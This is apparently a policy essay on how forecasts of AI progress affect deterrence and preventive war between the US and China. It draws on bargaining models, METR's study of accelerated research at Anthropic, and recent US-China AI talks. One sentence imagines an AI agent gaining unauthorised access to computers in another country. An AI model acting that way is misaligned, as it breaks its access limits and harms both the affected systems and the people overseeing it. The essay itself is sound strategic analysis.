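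The quality of these signals affects deterrence as well as forecasting. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, the main proposed trigger for sabotage is fully autonomous AI research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a less extreme threshold. The company will consider progress dramatically accelerated when capabilities are advancing twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, reads the same policy and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

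The threshold is a twofold speed-up, and METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3. Two parties could therefore accept the definition and the data and still disagree about whether a company had crossed the threshold. Between two nuclear powers, a similar disagreement could determine whether one felt entitled to attack.

### Whether clarity would come in time

In the waiting model, a declining state that is sure to learn the truth in time strikes today if its estimate is above 0.75, while one that will learn too late strikes today if its estimate is above 0.5.

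How much warning a government gets depends on how fast AI advances and how much of the progress outsiders can see. Suppose a government needs between 3 and 15 months after the first clear public sign to check the evidence, consult its allies and choose a policy, with every length of time in that range equally likely. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Kind of progress | Months between the first public sign and the closing of the window | Chance that the government understands in time | How sure it must be to strike today |
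|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60 | 100% | 0.75 |
| Fast | 9 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Fast, and hidden for the first six months | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |

The argument for waiting holds almost completely when progress is slow, but it fails completely if the government believes it would discover hidden progress too late, even if it has no idea whether any progress is hidden.

Evidence in METR's report suggests that AI progress was partly hidden for about a year. Progress began to accelerate around October 2025, but the public did not learn by how much until November 2026. From released models alone, one could have argued that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. The acceleration is clearer when one includes models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released.

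If the dates Lifland and colleagues calculated are right, METR's report came between three months and about a year and a half before a superhuman AI researcher arrives. In the table, that range runs from no useful warning to plenty of warning.

METR's team remained uncertain even after spending 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and its understanding of what might hold progress back changed several times. It found no evidence of a bottleneck over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. A foreign intelligence service with only a few stolen documents would know far less.

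There are two reasons to be more hopeful. First, warning of a power shift starts well before the shift itself. If adoption, military use and the rival's response take years, a government that recognises AGI when it arrives will still have time to learn what it means. Second, outsiders can shorten the period in which laboratories' advances are hidden. METR's study did this for one company, and Amodei proposed in September that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them. Sarma and colleagues recommend that laboratories record in a standard format how much of their research AI does. They expect companies to be reluctant to go first, and they warn that annual assessments would be too slow if major new capabilities arrived in the late 2020s.

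The first reason depends on when a strike stops being worthwhile, which could be before the power shift. Attacking one AI project would achieve little once several companies or both countries knew the method. A declining state might then conclude that its chance to strike was ending even though its military position had not yet changed. But a method that spreads so easily is unlikely to give one country a lasting advantage, which weakens the motive to attack.

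Rival governments in a fast AI race partly share the same uncertainty. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that policymakers find it hard to judge the pace because most research happens inside the laboratories. The American government may therefore know little more about an American company's progress than a foreign rival does. If so, Washington could not reassure Beijing about that progress, even if it wanted to.

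### Who should be told

Clark's dilemma is that informing a government's own leaders about AI may make them readier to attack. A forecaster could also inform the rival or publish the forecast.

The two-period model can compare these options. Suppose the declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning a war today, and both states expect that chance to fall to 0.75. The rising state concedes 0.85 of today's prize, which is just enough to keep the peace. A forecaster then discovers that the chance will actually fall to 0.65, or to 0.55.

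| Who learns the new forecast | If the chance will fall to 0.65 | If it will fall to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Peace | Peace |
| Only the rising state | Peace | Peace |
| Only the declining state | War | War |
| Both states | Peace | War |

When the shift is moderate, the danger comes from telling only the declining state about it. That state then wants 0.95 of today's prize, but the rising state sees no reason to offer more than 0.85. If both states know, the rising state offers 0.95 and they avoid war. When the shift is very large, no offer is enough, and Clark's worry is justified whether or not the rising state knows.

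Some of the rows that end in peace are not good outcomes. If nobody tells the declining state that its chance will fall to 0.55, it accepts a deal that leaves it 0.20 worse off than war would have. It would probably find out eventually, perhaps from its own spies during a crisis. Ignorance would also leave governments unprepared for a loss of control over AI.

Publication is the simplest way to inform both sides, but METR's report did so only in part. It gave METR's main conclusions, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

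Keeping the peace mainly requires that a rival know how fast progress is, not how to match it, so it is sensible to try to separate the two. But a rival that cannot check a figure may assume that the truth is worse or that the figure is propaganda. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting bodies should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that governments and international partnerships should share the work of validation. Beijing would find it much harder to dismiss a forecast that it had helped to check.

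Sarma and colleagues also recommend that forecasters show how a timeline would change under different policies, since leaders can learn little about what to do from a probability alone. This could ease Clark's dilemma. A leader who hears only that a rival will probably have AGI by 2028 has a deadline for acting. If the adviser can also estimate how much a joint slowdown or better defences would change the danger, the leader has options other than attacking.

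Beijing has been suspicious of American warnings before. The two governments discussed the dangers of AI in Switzerland in 2024. According to four attendees cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Later that year, however, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

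In 2026, Mythos's ability to break into computer systems alarmed the U.S. and Chinese governments. President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start talks on AI. After their September summit, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

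In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this.

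The incident channel would not give either side a forecast, because a laboratory whose research suddenly doubled in speed would have no incident to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

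Exchanging testing methods is more promising for improving precision. If American and Chinese evaluators measured models in the same way, the two governments could at least compare their estimates. In the bargaining model, disagreement between those estimates turns a moderate shift into a war. The governments would still have to decide whether to test unreleased models. Those models showed the acceleration at Anthropic most clearly, but they are also the ones companies are least willing to share.
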